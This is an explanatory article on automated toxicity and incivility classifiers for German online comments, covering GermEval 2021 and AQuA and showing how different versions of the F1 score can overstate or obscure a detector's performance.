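# Automated toxicity and incivility classifiers for online discussion: what their F1 scores do and do not show

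## What the classifiers detect, how they are trained and how F1 is computed

Automated toxicity and incivility classifiers are programs that label online comments with terms such as "insult" or "vulgar". News sites and social platforms use them to pick out comments for moderators, and social scientists use them to measure how rude people are in discussions with too many comments to read. Developers usually summarise a classifier's mistakes in an F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects both the uncivil comments it missed and the harmless comments it flagged.

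F1 comes in several versions, and the same program can score very differently on them. A detector that finds half of the insults in a set of comments, and is wrong half the time when it flags a comment, can have an F1 of 0.50, 0.72 or 0.90, depending on the version. Every version measures only how well the detector agrees with labels that people gave to a sample of comments, so it helps to know what the labels mean and where they come from.

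### Incivility, toxicity and hate speech

Communication researchers use *incivility* for talk that breaks a norm, but they disagree about which norms count. Esau's database entry for content analysts, *Incivility (Hate Speech/Incivility)* (2021), distinguishes social norms, such as the politeness a society or group expects, from democratic norms, which people break when they deny others their freedoms or reduce them to a stereotype. Some codebooks count only violations of democratic norms. Papacharissi's (2004) counts stereotypes, threats to democracy and threats to other people's rights as incivility but treats impoliteness separately, so a comment full of swear words can be civil. Seely's (2017) also counts vulgarity, shouting and sarcasm. Most of the classifiers follow this broader usage.

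Readers seem to distinguish intolerant comments from merely uncivil ones. In the experiments in *Differential perceptions of and reactions to incivil and intolerant user comments*, people found intolerant statements (offensive stereotypes, violent threats) more offensive and more harmful to society, and were more willing to delete comments that contained them. Merely uncivil statements had no such consistent effect. A single label for both swearing and stereotyping therefore groups comments that readers treat differently.

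The best-known definition of *toxicity* comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Judging toxicity therefore partly means guessing how readers will react, whereas a content analyst looks for particular features in the text. The service also scores some of those features separately, including insult, profanity, threat and identity attack, but its published list does not include sarcasm or shouting.

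Other projects define toxicity differently. GermEval 2021, a competition to build classifiers for German Facebook comments, counted a comment as toxic if it had at least one uncivil feature from a list. The list includes sarcasm and accusations of lying (Risch, Stoll and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task*), so a sarcastic remark counts as toxic whether or not it would drive anyone away. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) compared nine language models on five toxicity datasets, from news comments to gaming chats, each with its own working definition.

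*Hate speech* is narrower. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of it as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, race, gender, nationality or another part of their identity. International human rights law has no universal definition, and the UN's version excludes remarks about states, public officials and religious leaders. "The minister is an idiot" is therefore an insult, and toxic by most definitions, but it isn't hate speech. A politely worded claim that an ethnic group cannot be trusted is hate speech, and a program that has learned to detect rude words may well miss it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that a tool built for toxicity also measures hate speech, and find that researchers often do this without comment.

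### Five kinds of uncivil comment

Five categories recur in the German work on incivility: screaming, vulgarity, insults, sarcasm and discrimination. Risch and colleagues define all five, as does *AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), which combines 20 separate detectors into a quality score for comments. Their definitions are paraphrased here, each with an invented example.

| Category | Risch and colleagues | Behrendt and colleagues | Invented example |
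|---|---|---|---|
| Screaming | all-caps, at least twice, to imply volume | clusters of punctuation or capitals meant as screaming | "WHEN will the council FINALLY fix this bridge?" |
| Vulgarity | obscene, foul or boorish language | language unfit for civil discourse | "The new timetable is complete crap." |
| Insult | swear words and derogatory statements | insults towards one or more people | "You are too stupid to read a timetable." |
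| Sarcasm | ruthless, biting mockery | biting mockery that devalues its target | "Four cancelled trains in one week. Another triumph for our transport minister." |
| Discrimination | sweeping condemnation of entire groups | open or implied unfair treatment of groups or individuals | "People from across the river are thieves, all of them." |

The definitions differ on borderline cases. "Why?????" counts as screaming under Behrendt and colleagues' definition but not under Risch and colleagues', which requires capitals. The comment about the timetable attacks no person, so it is only vulgar in the AQuA scheme. GermEval's definition of insults includes swear words, so an annotator could reasonably label the comment both vulgar and insulting. The sarcastic example is hard to classify for a different reason, because it contains no rude words and only someone who knows that cancelled trains are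 no triumph can see the mockery.

A comment can also fit several categories. "BRAVO, you halfwit, only YOU could miss a bus that stops at your door" is screaming, insult and sarcasm. The 1,122 toxic comments in the GermEval training data have 1,577 labels across seven subcategories (the five in the table, plus discrediting someone and accusing someone of lying). Developers who want separate categories therefore usually build a yes-or-no detector for each one, with its own F1 score.

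### Making a classifier

Building a classifier starts with a collection of comments, and the choice of collection affects much of what follows. The main collection behind AQuA holds 13,587 comments from the Facebook pages of four German news outlets, covering twelve weeks for each outlet. It includes comments that the outlets had deleted or hidden, without which it would lack much of the worst material. The GermEval collection comes from the Facebook page of a single political talk show. Uncivil comments are a minority in both, and any one category is rare. Of the 3,244 GermEval training comments, 419 were sarcastic, 205 contained insults and 104 discriminated against a group.

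Next, researchers write a codebook, a manual that defines each category and explains how to label doubtful cases. The codebook also sets which labels coders can choose. GermEval has yes-or-no labels, while the coders behind the AQuA data used a four-point scale from "clearly not present" to "clearly present". To build a yes-or-no detector from data labeled on such a scale, researchers have to decide which points count as yes.

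Then people label the comments. To check that the codebook works, several coders label the same small batch independently, and the researchers compute Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters a lot when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 comments as insults and agree on 8 of them. They give 96 comments the same label, yet alpha is only about 0.78, because two people who each marked 10 comments at random would also agree on most comments. Researchers commonly require an alpha of at least 0.67. In the AQuA data, every category met that threshold on a batch of 130 comments, with an average of 0.83. Agreement varies by category, and among the earlier codebooks that Esau lists, alpha ranged from 0.61 for disparaging remarks about an idea or plan to 1 for vulgarity.

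Developers split the labelled comments into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, and keep the test set aside until the end, when they use it to compute the score they publish. Behrendt and colleagues divided 13,069 usable comments into 8,495 for training, 1,960 for validation and 2,614 for testing, roughly 65, 15 and 20 percent. When a category is rare, many developers also stratify the split, giving each set the same share of uncivil comments. The competition entry *ur-iw-hnt at GermEval 2021* (2021) used a stratified split with 80 percent of the labelled comments for training.

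A random split puts the same topics, slang and running jokes in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score. Risch and colleagues split by date instead. Their training comments are from January to July 2019 and their test comments are from September to December 2020, when the talk show had moved on to other subjects. This is closer to a moderator's situation, because the comments a moderator needs help with are always newer than the ones the model was trained on.

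From here developers can take one of three routes.

**Fine-tuning** starts from a language model such as BERT, released in 2018, which has already processed billions of words and turns a text into a long list of numbers. The developer adds a small layer that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. *WLV-RIT at GermEval 2021* (2021) describes a toxic comment classifier of this kind, in which the new layer receives the numbers for a special token that represents the whole comment. To train the model, the developer runs labelled comments through it and adjusts the weights in both the new layer and the language model to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty for a real insult with score *p* is −log *p*, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. For a comment that is not an insult, the penalty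 is −log(1 − *p*).

When insults are rare, a model can keep this penalty low by giving nearly everything a low score. A common remedy is to increase the penalty for errors on the rare category. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, fine-tuned a BERT-type model to sort reports of terrorist attacks by type and multiplied the penalty for each positive example by *N*/(*n* + 1), where *N* is the number of training texts and *n* the number of texts in the category. For the 104 discriminating comments at GermEval, that would give a weight of about 31. Meher's rarest type, hijacking, got a weight of 278, against 2 for bombings. The model still could not classify the rare types reliably, while on bombings it reached an F1 of 0.95. Meher attributes this to a lack of examples, which seems right, because weighting increases the influence of the 613 hijackings the model has but adds no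 new ones.

**Adapters** are small extra layers that a developer inserts into a language model and trains while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each adapter reduces the model's internal list of numbers to a much shorter one (from 768 numbers to 48, say), applies a simple non-linear function, expands the result to the original length and adds it to the original list. Behrendt and colleagues placed one adapter after the feed-forward part of each block of the network. They trained a separate set of adapters for each of their 20 categories, with ten passes through the training data per set, and kept the version with the best macro F1. Adapters save storage and make the model reusable, since detectors for five kinds of incivility need only one copy of the large model and five small files.

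**Prompting** requires no training on the task. The researcher gives a large language model the category's definition and the comment, and asks for a label in a fixed format. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, did this with nine models on 34 coding tasks from political science, using the original studies' coding instructions word for word where possible. Only 95 of 147,825 replies were unusable because they broke the format or contained a label outside the permitted list. But when Hilbig put ten texts into one prompt to save time, one model gave unusable replies for 72 percent of the items in one task. Hilbig's F1 scores cover only the usable replies, so a model that often fails to answer can look better than it is unless the failure rate is reported with the score.

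A prompted model needs no training set but still needs a test set. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that results varied with the prompt, the task and the model, and recommends separate validation for each application. Hilbig suggests 100 to 300 hand-labelled cases, which is rather few for a rare category. If one comment in ten is an insult, 300 cases contain about 30 insults. If a detector finds 15 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

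### From a score to a label

A fine-tuned model typically produces a score, such as 0.37, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Meher used 0.5. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes an add-on for the comment software Talk that rejects any comment whose Perspective score is above a threshold, which is 0.8 unless the site changes it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 percent of readers would object.

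Raising the threshold reduces the number of flagged comments. Usually a smaller share of the remaining flags are false alarms, but the classifier misses more real insults. Developers can choose a threshold that balances these errors on the validation set. Choosing it on the test set makes the score too high, because the threshold is then fitted to the comments meant to test it independently. A prompted model that answers only "insult" or "not insult" has no threshold, so the researcher can adjust the balance only by changing the instructions.

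### Precision, recall and the versions of F1

Comparing the predicted label with the human label for every test comment gives four counts. For an insult detector, true positives (TP) are insults it flagged, false positives (FP) are harmless comments it flagged, false negatives (FN) are insults it missed, and true negatives (TN) are harmless comments it left alone. All the usual metrics come from these counts.

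- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged comments that really are insults.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of insults that the detector flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- Macro F1 = (F1 of the insults + F1 of the other comments) / 2.
- Weighted F1 = (share of insults × F1 of the insults) + (share of other comments × F1 of the other comments).
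- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all comments.
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)), the correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 0 for a detector no better than chance.

F1 is a harmonic mean, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two ingredients. A detector with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18, so nobody can get a high F1 by flagging only the three most blatant insults in the file. The "F1 of the other comments" in macro and weighted F1 comes from the same formula with the roles swapped, as if harmless comments were the thing to detect. (Some researchers use the name macro F1 for a different formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them.)

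Two other metrics are computed from a classifier's scores, so they don't apply to a model that returns only labels. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen uncivil comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen civil one.

### One detector, several scores

If 100 of 1,000 comments are insults and a detector flags 100 comments, 50 of them correctly, it has 50 true positives, 50 false positives, 50 false negatives and 850 true negatives. Precision and recall for insults are both 50/100, so the insult F1 is 0.50.

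F1 can also be calculated for the harmless class. The detector left 900 comments unflagged, and 850 of these were harmless. There are also 900 harmless comments in all, so precision and recall for this class are both 850/900, and its F1 is 0.94. Macro F1 is the plain average of 0.50 for insults and 0.94 for harmless comments, or 0.72. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the comments, which gives 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.94, or 0.90. Accuracy is 900/1,000, also 0.90.

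These numbers are easier to interpret when compared with the results of useless programs. One such program flags nothing, and another flags 100 comments at random, about 10 of which happen to be insults.

| Program | Insult F1 | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, right on 50 of 100 flags | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
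| Flags 100 at random | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

(For the program that flags nothing, the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, which is set to 0 by convention.) The detector and the program that flags nothing have the same accuracy. Their weighted F1 scores differ by 0.05, because nine tenths of weighted F1 is the score on harmless comments, where flagging nothing works very well. Their F1 scores on insults differ by 0.5.

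Researchers like F1 mainly because its formula for insults leaves out true negatives, the harmless comments that a detector correctly ignores. In most discussions the bulk of comments are harmless and easy to recognise as such, so a metric that counts them will be high for almost any program. A further 10,000 true negatives would leave the detector's F1 at 0.50 but raise its accuracy above 0.99. Risch and colleagues ranked the GermEval teams by macro F1 and disregarded accuracy on similar grounds, because the classes are equally important to identify despite differing in size, and accuracy mostly reflects performance on the larger one.

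A single F1 score doesn't show the balance between false alarms and misses. Suppose that raising the threshold on the example detector leaves 40 flags, 30 of them correct, and that lowering it gives 250 flags, 75 of them correct. The insult F1 is 0.43 in both cases. With the high threshold, moderators read 40 comments and miss 70 of the 100 insults. With the low one, they read 250 and miss 25. Which threshold is better depends on how many moderators there are and how much harm a missed insult does. F1 ignores both factors, since its formula counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

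Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to F1 for people who use classifiers to count. In *Balanced Accuracy*, they consider programs that check language models' answers for rule violations, so that researchers can compare how often different models break the rules. They call F1's omission of true negatives a fatal flaw for this purpose. In one example, 83 of 1,000 answers broke a rule. Program A caught 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and program B caught 47 with 69 false alarms. F1, macro F1 and accuracy all favour B. Collot and colleagues prefer A because it separates the two classes better, with a recall averaged over violations and harmless answers of 0.81, against 0.75 for B.

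Their reasoning also applies to counting insults. The share of comments that a detector flags equals its recall times the true share of insults, plus its false-alarm rate times the share of all other comments. The example detector has a recall of 0.5 and wrongly flags 50 of 900 harmless comments, or 5.6 percent. In a discussion with 10 percent insults, it flags the correct share, but only because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel. In a discussion with 20 percent insults, it would flag 14.4 percent, so a researcher comparing the two discussions would find less than half of the real difference. This matters little to a moderator who wants a list of comments to review, for whom precision and recall on the insults are more useful. So I would not treat the objection as a reason to drop F1 everywhere.

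Readers need to know exactly which metric a researcher used, but papers often don't make this clear. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Macro F1 was the most frequent metric, but only 23.8 percent of the papers gave a formula, and 73.8 percent either gave no argument for their choice or used a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Hilbig, by contrast, states that the benchmark's main F1 column contains the F1 of the positive class for yes-or-no tasks, the average over the labels for tasks with several yes-or-no labels, and macro F1 for tasks with one label out of many.

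The class an F1 score is computed for matters as much as how scores are averaged across classes. The example detector's F1 of 0.94 on harmless comments is correct but of little use for judging how well it detects insults. The share of insults in the test set also matters, because precision falls as insults become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. A reader told only that an insult detector has an F1 of 0.90 cannot tell whether it finds about nine in ten insults or only five in ten.

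## GermEval 2021: toxic comments on a German talk show's Facebook page

GermEval is a series of competitions in German language processing that began in 2014. For the 2021 edition, Risch and colleagues asked teams to build yes-or-no classifiers for three kinds of Facebook comment: toxic ones, engaging ones that a moderator might want to highlight, and ones with factual claims that need fact-checking. They published an F1 score for every entry on the toxic task, plus precision and recall averaged over the toxic and non-toxic classes. Those averages and the class sizes are enough to work out how many toxic comments the leading entries found.

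### The comments and their labels

The data consist of 4,188 comments. The 3,244 training comments are from 2019, and the 944 test comments are from later editions of the show in autumn 2020. Four trained annotators labelled the training comments and six labelled the test comments.

The annotators saw each comment with the topic of the discussion and a user ID, and the organisers report that they also got some sense of how the discussions were going, which helped them interpret ambiguous remarks. According to the task page (GermEval, 2021), the released file contains only the text of each comment and its labels, with mentions of users, the show and its moderator replaced by placeholders. Some labels are therefore very hard to predict from the file. *Data Science Kitchen at GermEval 2021* (Hildebrandt, Boenninghoff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "ein schöner VW Golf Diesel.." ("a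 nice VW Golf diesel"), which the annotators labelled toxic. The comment may well have been nasty in its thread, but nothing in its text shows that.

A comment counted as toxic if it had any one of seven features. The table covers the five that recur in other German work on incivility.

| Category | Share of training comments | Share of test comments | Alpha, training | Alpha, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
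| Screaming | 5.0% | 9.2% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Vulgarity | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Insult | 6.3% | 7.2% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sarcasm | 12.9% | 27.0% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | 3.2% | 13.3% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Toxic (any of the seven) | 34.6% | 46.2% | not given | not given |

The test shares are based on the 1,092 comments in the set before the organisers removed some, as described below. The other two features are discrediting people or ideas, which fell from 11.0 to 2.4 percent, and accusing someone of lying, which rose from 4.1 to 6.9 percent.

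"Toxic" covered a different mixture of comments in the two samples. In the training data, 37 percent of toxic comments were sarcastic and 9 percent discriminated against a group, compared with 59 and 29 percent in the test data. The comments themselves may have changed, since by autumn 2020 people were arguing about the pandemic and the American election. But the annotators had also changed, and a single person relabelled the test comments for discrediting, which is why that category has no alpha. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

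The alphas all clear the usual minimum of 0.67, but they come from small batches of 105 training and 123 test comments. If discrimination was as rare in the training batch as in the training data, the batch contained about three cases of it, and one or two disagreements could have changed the alpha of 0.83 noticeably. The lower alpha for sarcasm in the test data is more reliable because it is based on perhaps 33 cases. Sarcasm is hard to label because annotators have to guess what the writer thinks.

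### One label for seven features

The organisers released only the combined label, so teams could not train a sarcasm detector or check how many of the toxic comments their models missed were sarcastic. Of the 504 toxic comments in the original test sample, 295 contained sarcasm and 209 did not. A program that found only the sarcastic ones would have a recall of 0.59, and one that found only the rest would have a recall of 0.41. A score for the combined label does not show which of these two kinds of toxic comment a detector can find.

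GermEval 2021 scores therefore don't measure how well a classifier detects insults, vulgarity or any other single category. Researchers who want separate detectors need data with separate labels, such as the related Facebook comments used for AQuA.

### The results

Twelve teams submitted 31 runs for the toxic task. Their macro F1 scores, which the organisers multiplied by 100, ranged from 35.97 to 71.75, with a median of 66.85. Always answering "not toxic" gives 38.62, and two runs scored lower. One of the ten models in *ur-iw-hnt at GermEval 2021* had learned to do this, and its score matched that baseline exactly. The team left that model out of the ensembles it submitted.

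The majority-class baseline is rather easy to beat, though. Opitz shows that, with the organisers' formula, random guessing has an expected score of 1 divided by the number of classes, or 50 out of 100 here. The best run scored less than halfway between that and a perfect score.

That run came from FH Aachen, a university of applied sciences. *FHAC at GermEval 2021* (Bornheim, Grieger and Bialonski, 2021) describes the entry as an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Half of the models started from GBERT, a German version of BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. The others started from GELECTRA, a German version of ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another program has swapped in.

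1. They cleaned the text by removing 18 duplicates from the training data, joining spaced-out words such as "A K T U E L L" and cutting long comments to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. They added a small classification layer to each language model and fine-tuned the whole model for up to ten passes through the data. Each model had its own random starting weights and its own random tenth of the comments held back.
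3. Every 40 updates they tested the model on the held-back comments, stopped when the score had failed to improve twice in a row, and kept the best version.
4. For each test comment they averaged the probabilities from 30 GBERT and 30 GELECTRA models and chose the more probable label.

Averaging helps because models trained on a few thousand comments pick up accidental patterns, which differ from model to model. In the team's cross-validation (training on four fifths of the training data, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating), scores rose quickly up to about 15 models. Beyond 30, neither the mix of models nor the number made much difference. A similar ensemble of 50 models scored 0.736 on toxic comments in cross-validation. The submitted ensemble scored 0.718 on the test set, only about two points lower, even though those comments came from later shows with other topics. Bornheim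 and colleagues later found a software bug in the run, but correcting it changed the toxic score only to 0.717.

The team's second-placed run combined 400 models and scored almost the same, 71.61. Only one set of whole numbers fits each run's published averages, and by those numbers the two runs behaved very differently.

| Run | Score | Toxic comments found (of 350) | False alarms (of 594 other comments) | Precision | Recall |
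|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 models, one task each | 71.75 | 192 | 83 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 400 models, three tasks at once | 71.61 | 275 | 201 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The winner missed 158 of the 350 toxic comments. The runner-up missed 75 but raised 118 more false alarms. The difference is probably due to the threshold. In the 60-model run, a comment counted as toxic if its probability was above one half, while for the 400-model run the team searched for the thresholds with the best F1 on the held-back comments. The 0.14-point gap in the ranking is irrelevant to a moderator choosing between the runs. One who reads every flagged comment before acting might well prefer the runner-up, and one who deletes flagged comments automatically should prefer the winner.

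### The 148 removed test comments

The organisers collected 1,092 test comments, of which 46.2 percent were toxic. They then removed 148, which brought the toxic share down to 37.1 percent, close to the 34.6 percent in the training data. They wanted to give supervised classifiers a chance to be effective. A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples, including how common toxic comments are among them, and it tends to flag too few when toxic comments become more common.

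Nearly all the removed comments must have been toxic, but the published counts are inconsistent. The number of toxic comments falls by 154, from 504 to 350, although only 148 comments were removed. Either a few labels changed or one of the counts is wrong. The organisers also give no breakdown by category for the remaining 944 comments, so we can't tell how many sarcastic comments remain.

The removal probably made little difference to the winning score. If the winner had still found 55 percent of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the others in the full sample, the organisers' formula would again give 71.7. F1 for the toxic comments alone would be slightly higher, 0.64 instead of 0.61, because precision rises when toxic comments make up a larger share of the sample.

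The discarded comments matter for measuring toxicity over time. The share of toxic comments rose by 11.6 percentage points between the two samples, but a classifier with the winner's recall and false-alarm rate would flag 28.1 percent of comments at the earlier level and 32.8 percent at the later one, a rise of only 4.7 points. The organisers had chosen later shows to make the test realistic, but discarding a third of the toxic comments to match the 2019 level made it less so, because a moderator in autumn 2020 would have had to deal with all of them.

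### Two formulas with the same name

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name for two different calculations. The more familiar one is the plain average of the class F1 scores. The GermEval organisers used the other one. They averaged precision over the two classes, did the same for recall, and took the harmonic mean of the two averages:

macro F1 = 2 × average precision × average recall / (average precision + average recall)

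The order of the steps matters because a harmonic mean is pulled toward the lower of its two values. In the plain average of the class F1 scores, low recall on toxic comments lowers the F1 of that class even if precision is high. In the organisers' formula, perfect recall on the other comments can offset that low recall before the harmonic mean is taken.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 400 are toxic. A cautious detector flags 40 comments, all of them toxic, while a balanced detector flags 370, of which 220 are toxic.

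| Detector | Precision, toxic | Recall, toxic | F1, toxic | F1, other | Average of the class F1 scores | Organisers' formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Balanced | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The balanced detector scores far higher than the cautious one by the plain average but slightly lower by the organisers' formula, even though the cautious detector misses nine in ten toxic comments.

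Opitz and Burst prove that the organisers' formula always gives a score equal to or higher than the average of the class F1 scores, and that the gap can approach 0.5. The gap is widest when a classifier has high precision and low recall on one class and the reverse on the other. They recommend using the average, and ask researchers to at least say which formula they use. Risch and colleagues published theirs, so anyone can check its effect.

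Averaging the F1 scores for toxic and other comments would change the GermEval results modestly. The winning run has an F1 of 61 on toxic comments and 81 on the others, so its average is 71.2 instead of 71.75, and it would still come first. The fourth-placed run, from the Fachhochschule Südwestfalen, made only 50 false alarms but found just 152 of the 350 toxic comments, and its score would fall from 70.73 to 68.3. That would put it behind the eighth-placed run, from the research centre DFKI, which found 198 toxic comments with 120 false alarms and would go from 68.59 to 68.5.

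### Results since 2021

In results from 2024 and 2025, newer language models did not score much higher on these comments than the 2021 entries did.

Leitner and Rehm (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of LLMs for German Text Classification*, tested newer models on the full toxic task with instructions only, with eight examples per label added to the prompt, and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Instructions only | With examples | Fine-tuned |
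|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| EuroLLM (9 billion) | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Teuken (7 billion) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The best of these, Teuken, scored 0.70, about 0.01 below the 2021 winner's 0.712. That is the winner's average of the class F1 scores, which is the fair comparison because Leitner and Rehm evidently average class F1 scores too. Some of their results on other tasks are far below the harmonic mean of the precision and recall they report. The improvement since 2021 is in convenience, because one fine-tuned model now nearly matches an ensemble of 60.

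Larger prompted models look stronger, but on a smaller test. *The Lou Dataset* (Waldis, Birrer and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 200 of the GermEval test comments, all with at least one gender-specific term such as *Gegner* ("opponents", in the masculine form). Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached a macro F1 of 68.7 from instructions alone and GPT-4o reached 67.9, while a fine-tuned GBERT-large reached 54.6. I would not read this as proof that prompting had overtaken fine-tuning on this task, because ensembles that included the same GBERT model scored above 71 on the full test set. GBERT's low score here is probably due partly to the choice of comments or the training set-up. Still, no team in 2021 had a model that scored in the high 60s without training on labelled GermEval comments.

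Waldis and colleagues tested whether gender-fair wording changes the predictions by producing six gender-fair versions of each comment. People wrote four of them, and a program made the other two by replacing the star in one of the written versions with a colon (*Gegner:innen*) or an underscore. The team then checked a sample by hand to make sure the labels still applied. On the toxic task, the version with a colon changed up to 10.9 percent of the predictions. An F1 score on the original comments does not show this, because errors in both directions largely cancel out.

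Newer German BERT-type models may do better than those of 2021. Wunderle, Ehrmanntraut and colleagues (2025), in *New Encoders for German Trained from Scratch*, report an average of 0.812 on classification tasks for their ModernGBERT, against 0.785 for GBERT-large, but give no separate figure for toxic comments. Their benchmark, SuperGLEBer, includes the toxic comment task. Wunderle, Pfister and Hotho (2025), in *Die SuperGLEBer at GermEval 2025 Shared Tasks*, found that this task and two others together rank 38 language models almost exactly as all 37 tasks do, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The task separates strong models from weak ones, even though the strong ones still make many mistakes on it.

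Later GermEval competitions have covered harmful social media posts, such as calls to action and support for violence. In the 2025 edition, Huber and Mariani (2025) achieved macro F1 scores of up to 0.78 with fine-tuned BERT models, clearly higher than the large language models they prompted. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system in which several large language models vote on each post. Neither result can be compared with the 71.75 from 2021, because the posts and categories are different.

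The lack of progress on the talk-show comments may be partly due to the task itself. No model, however good, can infer from "a nice VW Golf diesel" what the annotators knew about the thread. But the models that Leitner and Rehm tested were small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it is unknown how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. This is also becoming harder to test, because the test comments and their labels have been public since the competition, and Leitner and Rehm warn that their models may have been trained on them. A new model's high score could therefore reflect better understanding of the comments or memorized labels.

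## AQuA: five incivility detectors scored by weighted F1

AQuA, a set of 20 detectors that Behrendt and colleagues released in 2024, gives a separate score for each kind of incivility. Like the GermEval organisers, they worked with German Facebook comments, but their coders graded every category separately, from 0 (clearly absent) to 3 (clearly present). On held-back comments, the detectors for insults, discrimination, screaming and vulgarity had weighted F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.88, and the one for sarcasm scored 0.48. But when a category is rare, a program that never flags anything can reach a weighted F1 of 0.9.

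### How AQuA turns 20 grades into one

Behrendt and colleagues designed AQuA, short for "Additive deliberative Quality score with Adapters", to give each comment a single score for how much it contributes to *deliberation*, the political science term for discussion in which people give reasons, respond to each other and stay respectful. The comments come from an earlier study of how news outlets' moderation affects discussions, for which trained coders had graded each comment on 23 criteria. The team dropped some criteria, such as threats of violence, because they did not occur in the data, and added personal storytelling. This left 20 categories, including the five kinds of incivility.

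Each category has its own adapter inside multilingual BERT. Each adapter grades new comments from 0 to 3.

AQuA combines the grades using category weights based on laypeople's judgments. For 1,742 comments, the team had both the coders' grades and nine crowdworker verdicts per comment on whether it enriched the discussion. A category's weight is the correlation between its grades and the crowdworkers' majority verdict. AQuA multiplies each adapter's grade by the category's weight, adds up the 20 products and rescales the sum to a range of 0 to 5.

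The table gives some of the category weights and how much the final score changes when a comment's grade in that category rises from 0 to 3.

| Category | Weight | Effect of the top grade on the 0–5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | 0.395 | +0.89 |
| Gives reasons | 0.290 | +0.65 |
| Discrimination | 0.029 | +0.07 |
| Screaming | −0.019 | −0.04 |
| Vulgarity | −0.050 | −0.11 |
| Insult | −0.059 | −0.13 |
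| Sarcasm | −0.152 | −0.34 |

A comment with the top grade in all five kinds of incivility loses only 0.56 points, less than it would gain by proposing a solution. Discrimination slightly raises the score, but that is probably noise, because only 178 of the crowd-rated comments have a grade for discrimination and only 8 of those grades are above 0.

AQuA's combined score therefore depends very little on whether the five incivility adapters work. Anyone studying incivility with AQuA has to use the adapters' own grades, and the main evidence for trusting those grades is the adapters' test scores.

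### The German test scores

Behrendt and colleagues trained the adapters on three base models and compared them on the 2,614 test comments. "Cased" models distinguish capital from lowercase letters, while "uncased" models first convert all text to lowercase.

| Category | Multilingual BERT (cased) | Multilingual BERT (uncased) | German BERT (cased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
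| Discrimination | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Screaming | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Vulgarity | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Sarcasm | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Average of all 20 categories | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

AQuA uses the cased multilingual model because it had the best average score. All 20 adapters have to share one base model, so the vulgarity detector scores 0.74, although it reached 0.86 with the uncased model.

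The screaming category covers both capital letters and clusters of punctuation. An uncased model's input has no capitals, so "WHEN will the council FINALLY fix this bridge?" becomes an ordinary question. Surprisingly, the uncased model still scored 0.79, almost as high as the cased multilingual model and higher than German BERT, which is also cased. Perhaps most of the screaming comments in the data have clusters like "?????", which remain in every model's input. Or perhaps weighted F1 barely reflects how well a model detects screaming, since most of the score comes from comments without any.

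The insult scores are the same for all three models. This could be a coincidence of rounding, but it would also happen if none of the three insult detectors ever flagged a comment, since their predictions would then be identical.

### What a program that flags nothing would score

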